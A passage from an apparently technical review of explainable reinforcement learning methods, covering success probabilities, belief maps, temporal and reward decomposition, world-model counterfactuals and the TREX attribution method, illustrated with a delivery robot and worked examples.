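An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of about ten percentage points. Cruz and colleagues conclude that both alternatives are suitable replacements for the memory-based method. The learning-based estimates support this only moderately, since for one action they were slightly further from the standard than the noisy copy was. The standard is also imperfect because it counts every attempt since training began, including the clumsy early ones, so it lags behind the robot's current ability.

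The introspection-based estimates came closest, but Cruz and colleagues chose the shape of the logarithm to fit the behaviour of the other two methods, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. The formula measures distance. With a discount factor of 0.9, it subtracts about 2.3 percentage points for every remaining step, whether or not the step is risky. A robot that is certain to arrive gets an estimate of 77% if it is ten steps away and zero if it is 44 steps away. This hardly matters in six rooms, but in a long corridor the robot would report a low chance of success for a safe delivery.

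The researchers also used the formula on a simulated robot arm that sorted six objects using camera images. Picking up an object could then be explained as giving the arm a 59% chance of sorting everything, compared with 38% for moving left. The memory-based method can't handle camera images, so there was no standard to check these figures against. Counting how often the arm sorted all six objects after each first move would be a more direct check.

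If an agent's reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, with no discount, its Q-value is already the probability of success and needs no conversion. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses this fact to train agents that pursue written goals in text-based environments. For such agents, the difference between two actions' Q-values is the difference in their chances of success, which a developer could show directly to a user.

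Even with accurate estimates, "it had the best chance of success" explains very little once the robot is well trained. In the six-room task, the probabilities for left, right and staying all end up close together, at around 90% for the learning-based method, because both paths work and waiting for one step does little harm. Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. At the junction, the parcel will almost certainly arrive whichever way the robot turns, so both turns might score 99% if success means arriving. If success means arriving without touching anyone, the left turn might score 90%. People can't interpret the percentage without knowing the definition, so the percentage has to appear alongside the goal text.

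### A record of expected futures

Even a correct probability leaves out what the agent expects to happen on the way. Yau and colleagues store this in a belief map, **H**, which the agent learns alongside its Q-values. For each state and action, the map records how many times the agent expects to visit each state-action pair that could come later, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards.

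The update rule copies Q-learning, with the reward replaced by a mark:

$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\Big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}+\gamma\,\mathbf{H}\big(s_{t+1},\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a}Q(s_{t+1},a)\big)-\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The symbol **1** stands for a table with a 1 at the present state and action and 0 everywhere else. The agent adds this mark to the map for the best next action, and moves its old map part of the way towards the result. (The printed equation lacks the bracket that closes the map's arguments, so the last term seems to belong inside them. The paper's proof has the terms in the right places.)

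Let **R** be a reward map, a table of the reward for every state and action. A belief map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each of its entries by the matching reward and adding up the products gives the Q-value:

$$\sum_{s',a'}\mathbf{H}(s,a)[s',a']\;\mathbf{R}[s',a']=Q(s,a)$$

Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this holds throughout training if the estimates are in tables, both tables start at zero, and the reward depends only on the current state and action. At the start, both sides are zero. Now suppose the condition holds before an update. The new map is a blend of the old map, with weight 1 − α, and the target, with weight α. Multiplying the old map by the rewards gives the old Q-value, by assumption. Multiplying the target by the rewards gives the present reward from the mark, plus γ times the Q-value of the best next action. In symbols, with *m* as the best next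 action and a dot for multiplying and adding up:

$$\mathbf{H}_{\text{new}}\cdot\mathbf{R}=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big(r_t+\gamma\,Q_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1},m)\big)=Q_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)$$

The middle expression is the ordinary Q-learning update, so the condition still holds afterwards.

A small chain of states shows what the map adds. The agent starts at *s*<sub>0</sub>, where action *a*<sub>0</sub> leads to *s*<sub>1</sub> and action *a*<sub>1</sub> leads to *s*<sub>2</sub>, both without a reward. At *s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub> earns 2 and *a*<sub>1</sub> earns 1. At *s*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub> earns 1 and *a*<sub>1</sub> earns 2. Without discounting, both actions at *s*<sub>0</sub> have a Q-value of 2.

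| Later state and action | Reward | Belief map for *a*<sub>0</sub> at the start | Belief map for *a*<sub>1</sub> at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub> | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub> | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *s*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub> | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *s*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub> | 2 | 0 | 1 |
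| Q-value | | 2 | 2 |

The Q-values are equal, but no entry is above zero in both maps. If *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> were two corridors, a user could see from the maps which one the robot expected to be in.

The condition also holds for an agent that has barely begun to learn. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the agent goes through *s*<sub>1</sub> twice, collecting a reward of 2 each time. The Q-value of *a*<sub>0</sub> at the start is then 0.5. Its belief map has 0.75 for the first move and 0.25 for the rewarded one, which gives the same value, since 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

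This guarantee applies to the Q-values, not the world. If the agent's estimates are wrong, its belief map is wrong in the same way, which helps a developer find out where the estimates came from. The map doesn't affect the agent's actions, because the agent chooses them using Q-values alone. "Belief" and "intention" are therefore convenient names for a record of the experience that produced the Q-values.

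A belief map does not identify the goal either. The robot may expect to spend more time in the lift than at any desk, and only the reward map shows that the reward is at the desk. Even a reward map would not be enough in the original CoinRun levels, because the coin is at the right-hand end, so a map that showed the agent reaching the coin would also show it reaching the end.

### Blackjack, a balancing pole and a taxi

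Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three standard problems. In one, the agent played 500,000 games of a simplified blackjack in which it could only take another card or stop. When it held 10 and the dealer showed 7, the map for taking a card had most of its weight on high totals, with a peak at 20 because so many cards count as ten. A developer can see from this map that the agent expects to keep drawing until its total is high enough.

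They also trained a second blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded games, and it played badly. When the agent had a total of 7 against the dealer's 5, its belief map gave too much weight to going bust after drawing a card, which explains why it stopped drawing too early. The Q-values would have shown only that the agent rated drawing lower than it should.

In cartpole, an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Yau and colleagues divided the positions and speeds into 162 coarse states and compared the belief map with a simulation of the trained agent. The simulation followed the same path on every run because nothing in this problem is random, but the belief map was spread over many more states. They attribute the difference to the coarse states, since each covers many slightly different positions that lead to different futures, and the agent can't tell which position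 it is in.

In the third problem, a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Early in a trip, the map covered several possible routes, including the outward and return journeys, but it narrowed to the shortest route to the destination as the taxi went on. Subtracting one action's map from another's gives a contrastive explanation. In one state, the maps for driving east and driving south showed two separate routes, which Yau and colleagues present as a real case of the ambiguity in the chain. They call the two routes equally good, although the agent's Q-values for them were 7.71 and 7.08. In another state, the map showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck.

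Yau and colleagues confirmed numerically that the consistency condition held, but their proof covers only estimates stored in tables. A deep network starts with random weights, so the two sides of the condition are unequal before the first update. Later updates don't make them exactly equal, because changing the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others, and the shift can differ in the network that learns the maps. The networks still produced recognisable routes in the taxi problem, but the researchers accept that with a deep network, their method could attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

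The size of the maps is the more immediate obstacle. The taxi problem has 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 combinations. Each combination has a map with 3,000 entries, so a full set contains 9 million numbers. A delivery robot with 10,000 states and 4 actions would need 1.6 billion numbers. Yau and colleagues suggest recording concepts instead of states. A chess program's map could then show that a move leads to a pinned knight, without listing every position in which that happens.

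Researchers who build agents already use compressed maps of this kind. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces them to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 and which records how likely an agent is to reach each future state. Later work replaced the states with features, numerical descriptions that many states can share. *BeJEPA* (2026) applies the idea to controlling a simulated humanoid. Its network predicts a summary of the states the body will pass through, and multiplying the summary by a description of the goal measures how well the two match. This is the same calculation as the consistency condition. But because a network learned these features, a person could not tell what most of the numbers in the summary meant. A developer would have to choose features with names before showing them to anyone.

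### How far the impossibility theorem reaches

Changing an agent's training is a demanding requirement, but Yau and colleagues argue that it is unavoidable. Their theorem states that in any problem with several optimal policies, nobody can produce this kind of explanation after training. They prove it with the chain example, where an observer who knows only that the starting state has a value of 2 can't tell whether the agent expects to go through *s*<sub>1</sub> or *s*<sub>2</sub>.

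This claim is correct for values, and it holds even without a tie. A Q-value of 5 could come from a certain reward of 5 or from a 50% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing, so a program that reads only the Q-value cannot recover the expected future.

Most people who want to explain a trained agent have more than one number, though. An observer with the full table of Q-values and a plan of the chain can work out that taking *a*<sub>0</sub> leads to *s*<sub>1</sub>, where the agent will take *a*<sub>0</sub> again because 2 is more than 1. After training, this reproduces the belief map exactly. If an entrance is added before *s*<sub>0</sub>, the agent reaches a tie halfway, and the table doesn't show how it will choose. If the observer can run the trained policy in a simulator, she will see which path it takes, or how often it takes each.

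The theorem doesn't rule out simulation, and Yau and colleagues use simulations themselves for comparison. They cite a 2018 method by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues that explains actions by running the policy forward. They wanted an alternative because a simulation shows what the agent will do, while a belief map shows what it learned to expect. The two can differ if the world changed after training, the learning method has systematic errors, or the agent learned from a selective set of stored experiences.

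After builders walled off the robot's right-hand corridor, a simulator that includes the wall shows the robot turning right and getting stuck, while the belief map from its training shows it reaching the desk. Someone who asks what will happen next needs the simulation, but a developer who asks why the robot still turns right needs the map, because the Q-value of 5 comes from trips that used to end at the desk.

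This supports a narrower claim than the theorem makes. Q-values alone don't preserve the experience that produced them, so anyone who wants a record of that experience should save it during training. If the developers still have the original training environment, running the policy there will usually approximate that record, but it would not have revealed the mistaken expectation of the blackjack agent that learned from too few games.

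Later work explains expected outcomes for agents that were already trained. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained a taxi agent by Q-learning, then trained separate programs to predict what its policy would lead to. This was possible because they could still collect new experience from the environment. The programs predict the consequences of the finished policy and don't recover what the agent learned to expect, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

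Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, agree that nobody can split a finished Q-value into the separate rewards behind it. They take agents trained on Atari games and retrain a copy of each to predict its next rewards one by one. The copies scored about as well as the originals. In Breakout, for example, the copy scored 399 and the original 386.9. However, the explanations describe the copy, which has had up to five million more training steps and may not estimate future rewards quite as the original did.

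*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent's policy can contain much more information than its values reveal. If an agent can pursue many different goals, including long sequences of them, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct approximately how its environment responds to each action. The reconstruction is more accurate when the agent is more competent or can handle longer sequences. The proof only covers agents that accept a goal as an input, so it doesn't show that the same is true of a robot that has only ever had one goal.

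### When the outcome is due

A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, which hides their order. Ruggeri and colleagues object that a user often wants to know when something will happen. They split each value by time step:

$$Q=O_0+\gamma\,O_1+\gamma^2\,O_2+\dots$$

*O<sub>h</sub>* is the expected outcome *h* steps after the action. If the outcome is an event, such as picking up the passenger, *O<sub>h</sub>* is the probability that the event happens at that step. The method learns these values by estimating the discounted total up to each step, subtracting the total up to the previous step, and removing the discount from the difference.

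Their taxi uses fuel, and it gets stuck in traffic on a tenth of its moves. With 10 units of fuel, the explanation showed the taxi collecting its passenger after four or five steps and finishing after nine or ten. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and collecting the passenger from about step 18. A user who saw both explanations could work out the fuel level at which the policy switches plans, which she could not have learned from either Q-value.

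Because the taxi problem is small, the researchers could compare the predictions with exact answers. The mean squared errors were all below 0.0006, and the researchers describe the explanations as reliable. But for actions the taxi chose, the worst prediction for each kind of event was typically off by between 0.12 and 0.28. For actions it did not choose, the worst errors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.78. Contrastive questions are about actions the taxi did not choose, so a user who asks one could occasionally get a badly wrong answer.

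Towers and colleagues illustrate the use of timing with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which makes the two routes look much alike. Splitting the Q-values by step shows that the upper path gives nothing until the fifth step, when the whole 3.26 arrives, while the lower path gives 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 on successive steps. Both routes collect the same total reward before discounting, but the drone gets some of it sooner by going down. In Space Invaders, one of the retrained agents expected a reward every eight or nine steps, about as often as it could shoot an alien. These explanations show the size and timing of the rewards but not what the rewards are for, so a person who doesn't know the goal still has to guess it.

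### Explanations from a world model

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how the surroundings will change after each action. A developer can use this model to predict what would follow a left or right turn, and show the user both predictions. A model trained before the builders came would predict that the right turn leads to the desk, so running the policy inside the agent's own model gives something close to a belief map. However, Ruggeri and colleagues point out that small errors add up along a predicted path. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and a mistake is never undone, a 20-step prediction has only a 67% chance of being right throughout.

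Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, argue that predicting the alternative is not enough. The woman at the junction wanted a left turn because she knows what it would have led to, but she doesn't know what would have made the robot take it. To find out, the researchers train a second network, the reverse world model, on the same experience in reverse order. It takes an action and the state that should follow, and generates a picture of the state that should have come before. For a left turn at the junction, it might generate a picture of an empty left-hand corridor.

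Singh and colleagues built their method on DreamerV3, an existing method for training agents with a world model. Their agents made coffee in a simulated kitchen, following invented recipes with ingredients such as lava. The researchers deliberately trained the agents too narrowly, so that they failed whenever somebody moved, blocked or removed an object. For chosen moments in a failed attempt, the explanation showed a snapshot of the real kitchen next to the kitchen the agent would have needed. The researchers hope such pictures will help users who can't retrain an agent but may be able to fix its surroundings, for example by putting a missing object back. To test whether the pictures helped people find out what had gone wrong, they ran a trial in which 37 people saw the pictures and 33 did not.

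The reverse model doesn't use the policy when it generates a picture. It learned which states tended to come before an action during training, and the agent may have taken that action to explore. The developers could check each picture by giving it to the policy and seeing whether the agent chooses the action the user wanted. Singh and colleagues note that the pictures depend on how well training covered the situation, and that world models tend to lose information the policy doesn't need.

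What-if answers from any learned model have a more basic limitation. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) points out that a network fitted to recorded data doesn't automatically predict what an action would cause. Suppose the delivery robot has only ever turned left when the corridor was empty, and the model's inputs don't include crowding. The model will predict that left turns are quick, because all the recorded ones were. That prediction would be wrong if someone made the robot turn left into a lunchtime crowd. A developer can reduce the problem by adding crowding to the inputs and by having the robot sometimes turn left when it otherwise wouldn't, though these extra turns are harder to justify in a corridor full of people than in a simulator.

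Even a perfect picture of an empty corridor would only partly answer the woman's question. She would learn that the crowd kept the robot from turning left, but not whether the robot avoids crowds to protect people or because stopping and starting drains its battery.

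## Explaining a choice by the separate objectives behind it

Telling her the robot's goal would not settle this. "Deliver parcels without bumping into people" includes two objectives, speed and safety, but doesn't specify how much of one the robot gives up for the other. The same description would fit a robot that accepts a two-minute delay to avoid a crowd and one that accepts only ten seconds. Developers can add an example, such as "even if that makes a delivery two minutes late", but one example doesn't cover a half-full corridor or a parcel that is already late.

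The robot's Q-values give only the result of this trade-off. The cautious robot's totals of 3 for left and 5 for right show that it prefers to turn right, but not which objectives account for the preference.

### Splitting a Q-value into named parts

Many reward functions start out as sums. The robot's might give points for a prompt delivery and deduct points for bumps, and one reward function for the video game Dota 2 added up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Ordinary training software passes the agent only the total. Reward decomposition keeps the amounts apart. Earlier researchers had used it to speed up learning, and in 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned it into a method of explanation. If *C* is the set of named parts, then

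$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a)\qquad\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s,a)$$

Each *Q<sub>c</sub>* is the future reward of one kind that the agent expects after the action. For the cautious robot, the parts might be these:

| Part | Turning left | Turning right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Safety | −5 | −1 | +4 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | +2 |

The last column is a reward difference explanation. Turning right scores 2 points lower on delivery than turning left, and 4 points higher on safety. These numbers are comparable only because the developers scored minutes and bumps on the same scale. A robot that gave safety a quarter of this weight would turn left.

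To learn the parts, the agent keeps a separate estimate for each one and updates them all after every step:

$$Q_c(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q_c(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big(r_{c,t+1}+\gamma\,Q_c(s_{t+1},a^{+})-Q_c(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here *a*<sup>+</sup> is the action with the highest total value in the next state. Because every part uses the same *a*<sup>+</sup>, the updates add up to the ordinary Q-learning update, so the split doesn't change what the agent does when the values are stored in tables. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that in this case, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, each part converges to its correct value for the best policy.

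An older method, HRA, estimates the value of each action separately for each objective, as if the agent will next do whatever is best for that objective alone. In one test, an HRA agent moved around a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. When it stood directly below a treasure worth 15, moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the game. Instead, it walked into the wall on its right until time ran out. The total for moving right counted both the gold and the treasure, because each estimate assumed that the agent would go for that objective next. Another older method avoids this mistake, but its estimates include the effects of the random moves that an agent makes while exploring. A delivery robot trained that way might report a safety risk that came mostly from its own random swerving.

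A developer who has stored a belief map could use it to calculate each objective's part of the Q-value. Multiplying the map by all the rewards gives the full Q-value, so multiplying it by the safety rewards alone gives the safety part. With tabular methods, this would work even if the developer chose how to split the rewards only after training.

### The smallest sufficient reason

Anyone can read a table with two parts, but a table with ten or more can overwhelm people. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Let Δ<sub>c</sub> be the difference in part *c* between the chosen action and the alternative, and let *d* be the sum of all the disadvantages, counted as positive numbers. The set is then

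$$\mathrm{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

At the junction, *d* is 2. Safety contributes 4, so safety alone is sufficient.

A second set, MSX<sup>−</sup>, contains the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. It is the smallest group of disadvantages whose total exceeds the sum of the first set's advantages with the smallest one left out. At the junction, safety is the only advantage in the first set, so the sum without it is 0, and the loss of 2 on delivery exceeds that. In words, the robot turned right because that was safer, although it made the delivery slower.

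The calculation shortens the explanation more when there are more parts. Suppose a route gains 3 on safety and 2 on quietness, and loses 3.2 on delivery and 0.3 on battery charge. The losses add up to 3.5, so safety alone is no longer enough to justify the route, and the explanation must include quietness too. The loss on delivery alone exceeds the gain on safety, which is enough to show why quietness is needed, so the explanation can leave out the battery.

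A year earlier, Erwig, Fern and colleagues tried a simpler version in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, using a game whose reward had nine parts, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning strikes. Compared with moving up, moving right had four disadvantages totaling 0.20, and it took advantages on three fruits, totaling 0.22, to outweigh them. Compared with moving left, an advantage of 0.14 on one fruit was enough. Across all pairs of actions, a single part was enough in the vast majority of cases. The game was small and its fruits never moved, so this is only weak evidence that explanations would stay as short in a game like Dota 2.

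A short explanation can leave out what a particular reader cares about. The technician who charges the robot would want to know about the battery even though it didn't affect the decision. And "safer" names an objective without mentioning the crowd, so the woman waiting for her parcel can't tell what would have to change for the robot to turn left. A 2022 survey, also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, says that explanations based on rewards generally need further steps before people can act on them. One such step would be to add what the robot perceived, as in "The robot turned right because the left corridor was crowded, and for this robot avoiding a crowd was worth a slower delivery."

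### What the parts revealed to developers

So far, people who build agents have benefited most clearly. Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward in Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. Landing safely earns 100 points and crashing loses 100. To guide the agent during training, the designers had also included extra points, called shaping rewards, for behavior such as slowing down or getting closer to the landing pad.

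The trained agent landed safely and consistently. Yet the minimal explanation for firing the main engine near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The rewards for landing and crashing hardly influenced that decision or the decisions at most other moments. Someone who explained the agent's behavior by its goal of landing safely would have given the wrong reason for nearly every choice.

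Ng, Harada and Russell's additions to the reward lower the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so they would cancel out in any comparison of two actions. The shaping rewards in Lunar Lander didn't cancel out. Either they were of a different kind that could change which policy is best, or the agent's estimates of them were wrong.

The split also exposed an error in training. In an agent trained with HRA, some parts that consisted only of penalties had large positive values, even though penalties can't add up to a positive number. The researchers traced this to the program that adjusts the network, which produced small positive estimates early on that later updates amplified. A single total combining rewards and penalties would not have revealed the error. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies the same kind of diagnosis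 to actor-critic agents.

### Splitting by time instead of by source

Temporal reward decomposition, a method from Towers and colleagues, splits the Atari agents' Q-values by time step. For each action, the network outputs *N* + 1 numbers, one for each of the next *N* steps and one for everything after that. For long tasks, each number can cover several steps, so six numbers can describe the next 30 steps in groups of five.

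Training the network on the sum alone did not work, presumably because many different lists have the same sum. The researchers instead gave every number its own target. The first number's target is the reward the agent has just received. Each later number's target is the discounted value of the number one place earlier in the list for the best action in the next state, because a reward that is four steps away now will be three steps away after the next move.

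Subtracting one action's list from another's gives a contrastive explanation. In the submarine game Seaquest, comparing firing with waiting showed a spike in favour of firing, followed shortly by a spike in favour of waiting, and then no difference. The agent probably expected to fire a moment later if it didn't fire now, so waiting would only delay the reward. In Breakout, the researchers mapped which areas of the screen influenced each prediction. The ball mattered most for the next reward, and the bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away.

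The Atari agents' training clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so prizes of 10 and 200 points both count as 1. This makes the source of a reward even harder to guess from these lists. Towers and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of split in future work. For the delivery robot, this would give a grid with objectives as rows and time steps as columns. The grid might show that almost all of the −5 for safety on the left falls within the next few seconds, which would suggest that the robot could wait for the crowd to pass.

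Towers (2025) intends the reward charts in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* for people with a strong understanding of reinforcement learning, and uses a language model to summarise them for everyone else.

### Tracing the influence of each reward

Both kinds of split change what the agent's own network learns. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train extra networks alongside it. Each of these influence predictors learns how strongly one source of reward, such as a flight of stairs, affects each state and action:

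$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=|r^{c}_{t+1}|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

The bars turn penalties into positive numbers, so *U<sub>c</sub>* measures the strength of an influence but not its direction. When a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the method simulates the path the agent will follow and the path the user's action would lead to. It then compares the average influences along both and fills in a prepared sentence, such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer". The predictors supply only the comparison, so the wording about fear comes from the template.

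The formula has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. Its maximum assumes that the agent will head for the source next, the same assumption that sent the treasure-hunting agent into a wall. If the source is a danger, the maximum corresponds to the quickest route into it. When a robot passes the stairs, always at a safe distance, the formula would still give the stairs a strong influence because they are near. The number is therefore a better measure of how close the danger is than of how likely the agent is to meet it.

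In the first experiment, agents crossed a small grid with dangerous objects. The action favoured by the predictors' combined outputs matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, or 76% with a trained classifier. Agreement rose to 83% where at least one influence was strong. One reason for the mismatch may be that the predictors used a discount factor of 0.5 and the agent used 0.99. A reward five steps further away keeps about 95% of its value for the agent but only 3% for the predictors.

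The second experiment used fifteen predictors in Crafter, a game of survival and toolmaking. Over nine runs, the positive influences minus the negative ones matched the agent's own estimate of future reward to within 3.13% on average. The predictors here learned by a different method, from the agent's own behaviour, which may explain the closer fit. But the test checks only the total. The robot's left turn would still come to 3 if delivery were estimated at 6 and safety at −3, and an explanation based on those estimates would understate both.

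Crafter also shows how a name can mislead. The developers cast their agent as a digger looking for a diamond, and penalised it for acting out of character, for example by making swords or killing. A predictor called "Murder tracking" follows the penalty for defeating a zombie. One sample explanation mentions the agent "avoiding dangerous zombies", which a reader would take to mean that zombies might hurt it. They might, but a separate predictor tracks the agent's health, and the zombie penalty was for hurting zombies.

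### Trade-offs between whole policies

Reward decomposition explains a choice made with fixed weights. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate during training and lets a user state a preference as weights, such as 0.75 for speed and 0.25 for saving energy. It usually produces a set of Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that each can be beaten on one objective only by a policy that does worse on another.

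A contrastive explanation can then compare two policies. Suppose one delivery policy averages four minutes per parcel with six close passes a day, and another averages five minutes with two. The explanation for choosing the second is that it takes a minute longer per parcel but avoids four close passes a day, a trade-off that a building manager could accept or reject. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related method by Bica and colleagues, which explains an expert's decisions by working out the expert's preferences between alternative outcomes.

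Comparisons of this kind help someone pick a policy but don't identify which behaviour produces the scores. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, try to find out by removing behaviours one at a time. Their method, TREX, has five steps:

1. Record the trained agent under one preference. The experiments used 25 runs of up to 500 steps, with a random action 5% of the time.
2. Cut the recordings into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, and convert each piece into a list of numbers with a neural network.
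3. Sort similar pieces into clusters.
4. Train one copy of the agent on all the pieces, then train further copies that each leave out one cluster.
5. Compare the copies' scores on each objective.

For each objective *i*, the comparison is the fraction of the full copy's score that disappears with the cluster. The attribution score then measures how far the balance between the two objectives has moved:

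$$\Delta R^{i}=\frac{R^{i}_{\text{full}}-R^{i}_{\text{without}}}{R^{i}_{\text{full}}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{RAS}=\left|\,w_1\Delta R^{1}-w_2\Delta R^{2}\right|$$

The weights *w* are the user's preference. (The printed formula has the first objective in both places, but the results for two of the three robots fit the version above.)

The researchers tested TREX on three simulated robots. HalfCheetah runs on two legs and Swimmer moves through a fluid, and both have to balance speed against energy. The four-legged Ant has to cover distance in two directions at once. HalfCheetah gave the clearest result, with equal weight on both objectives:

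| Pieces used to train the copy | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Leaving out cluster 0 made the robot 34% faster but reduced its energy saving by 15%. This fits the recordings from that cluster, which showed small, slow hops. (The paper's discussion reverses this result, but its table and its description of the recordings agree with each other.) Leaving out cluster 2, which contained long, fast strides, had the opposite effect. Cluster 1 is harder to explain because the researchers describe its strides as fast too, yet the robot sped up without them.

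In Ant, one cluster showed the robot moving diagonally. Without that cluster, the distances in both directions fell by about 13% or 14%. Its attribution score was only 0.004, because the balance between the objectives had barely changed. A behaviour can therefore be important even if its score is low.

TREX explains copies of the agent, and the difference between a copy and the original can be as large as the effects TREX measures. In Swimmer, with most of the weight on saving energy, the original agent scored 51 for speed and the full copy scored 70. Copies that each left out one cluster scored between 50 and 86, and three of them were closer to the original than the full copy was. The tables also give only one number per copy and don't show how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the training, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The scores aren't comparable between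 robots either, because those for HalfCheetah leave out the preference weights. With the weights included, HalfCheetah's highest score would drop from 0.488 to 0.244, below Swimmer's highest of 0.363.

A cluster may also contain more than one behaviour, as Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge some of theirs seem to. Towers compared skills that an algorithm had found in Breakout with skills labelled by hand. Examples of each hand-labelled skill resembled one another more than they resembled examples of the other skills, but for two of the algorithm's four skills, the examples resembled those of a different skill more than they resembled one another. Towers studied a different algorithm and game from Rajapakse and colleagues, but the result is a good reason to watch the recordings before naming a cluster.

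### What a named part can and cannot tell

TREX forms its clusters automatically, but in reward decomposition the developer chooses the parts, and that choice can change the explanation even when the robot acts the same way. Suppose the developers divided safety into five parts, for staff, visitors, cleaners, porters and children, and going right gained 0.8 on each. The total gain would still be 4, but it would now take three parts to outweigh the loss of 2 on delivery, and any three would do. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties by lexicographic order, which for named parts would mean alphabetical order. The explanation would therefore mention children, cleaners and porters, and a visitor could wrongly conclude that the robot gave her safety less weight.

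A part's name can also suggest that it covers more than its reward measures. If the "safety" part counts only bumps that a sensor detects, it doesn't cover frightening somebody or blocking a fire exit. A developer could avoid this by using the less reassuring but accurate name "expected bumps".

Even an accurate name for a part only describes the reward its estimate was trained on, and the estimate may have learned to respond to something else. In CoinRun, decomposition would have produced a single part called "coin", although the critic's estimates depended on the end wall, not the coin. A chart would have shown the "coin" estimate rising as the agent ran past a coin. In the treasure grid, Juozapaitis and colleagues compared every part with its exact value and found almost no error, but they did so on the same grid the agents had trained on.

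The delivery robot could fail in the same way. Suppose every crowd in its first building was noisy, and its safety estimate came to depend on the noise. In a library, a silent crowd on the left might leave the safety part for turning left at −1, so the total would be 7 and the robot would turn left into the crowd. Its chart would still accurately show its estimates. Developers could find the problem beforehand by asking people to stand quietly in the left corridor and watching the separate parts. The total might change for several reasons, but if the safety part stayed at −1 while the corridor filled up, they would know which estimate to retrain.

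## Explaining behaviour when the goal can change

Even with an accurate safety estimate, which way the robot turns depends on how heavily it weighs safety against speed, and people can change that weighting. If they change it at midday, the robot may go right in the morning and left in the afternoon past the same crowd, and a correct chart of either decision won't explain the difference. Dazeley and colleagues recommend goal explanations for this kind of case.

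### Four kinds of change

An agent's goal can change when it completes one subgoal and moves on to the next, or when a change in its disposition puts a different objective first. A user can also give it a new goal or new weights, and developers can edit the reward function and retrain it. In each case, a full explanation covers the current goal, the former goal, what triggered the change, who or what made it, and how it affected the agent's action.

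| Change | Former goal | Current goal | Trigger | Who or what made it | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next subgoal | reach the lift | reach the desk | the lift arrives at the right floor | the robot, following the order of the task | drives out instead of waiting |
| Disposition | urgent | cautious | the robot counts more than eight people | the robot, by a rule its developers wrote | right instead of left |
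| User's instruction | cautious | urgent | a parcel that can't wait | the dispatcher | left instead of right |
| Retraining | cautious | urgent | months of complaints about late parcels | the developers | left instead of right, on every similar trip |

When an agent moves to its next subgoal, its final goal stays the same, so a short explanation is usually enough, such as "It has reached your floor and is now heading for your desk." The previous subgoal matters mainly when the agent has not finished it. If a delivery robot drives away from a lift it was waiting for, people will want to know whether it has given up on the delivery or will come back.

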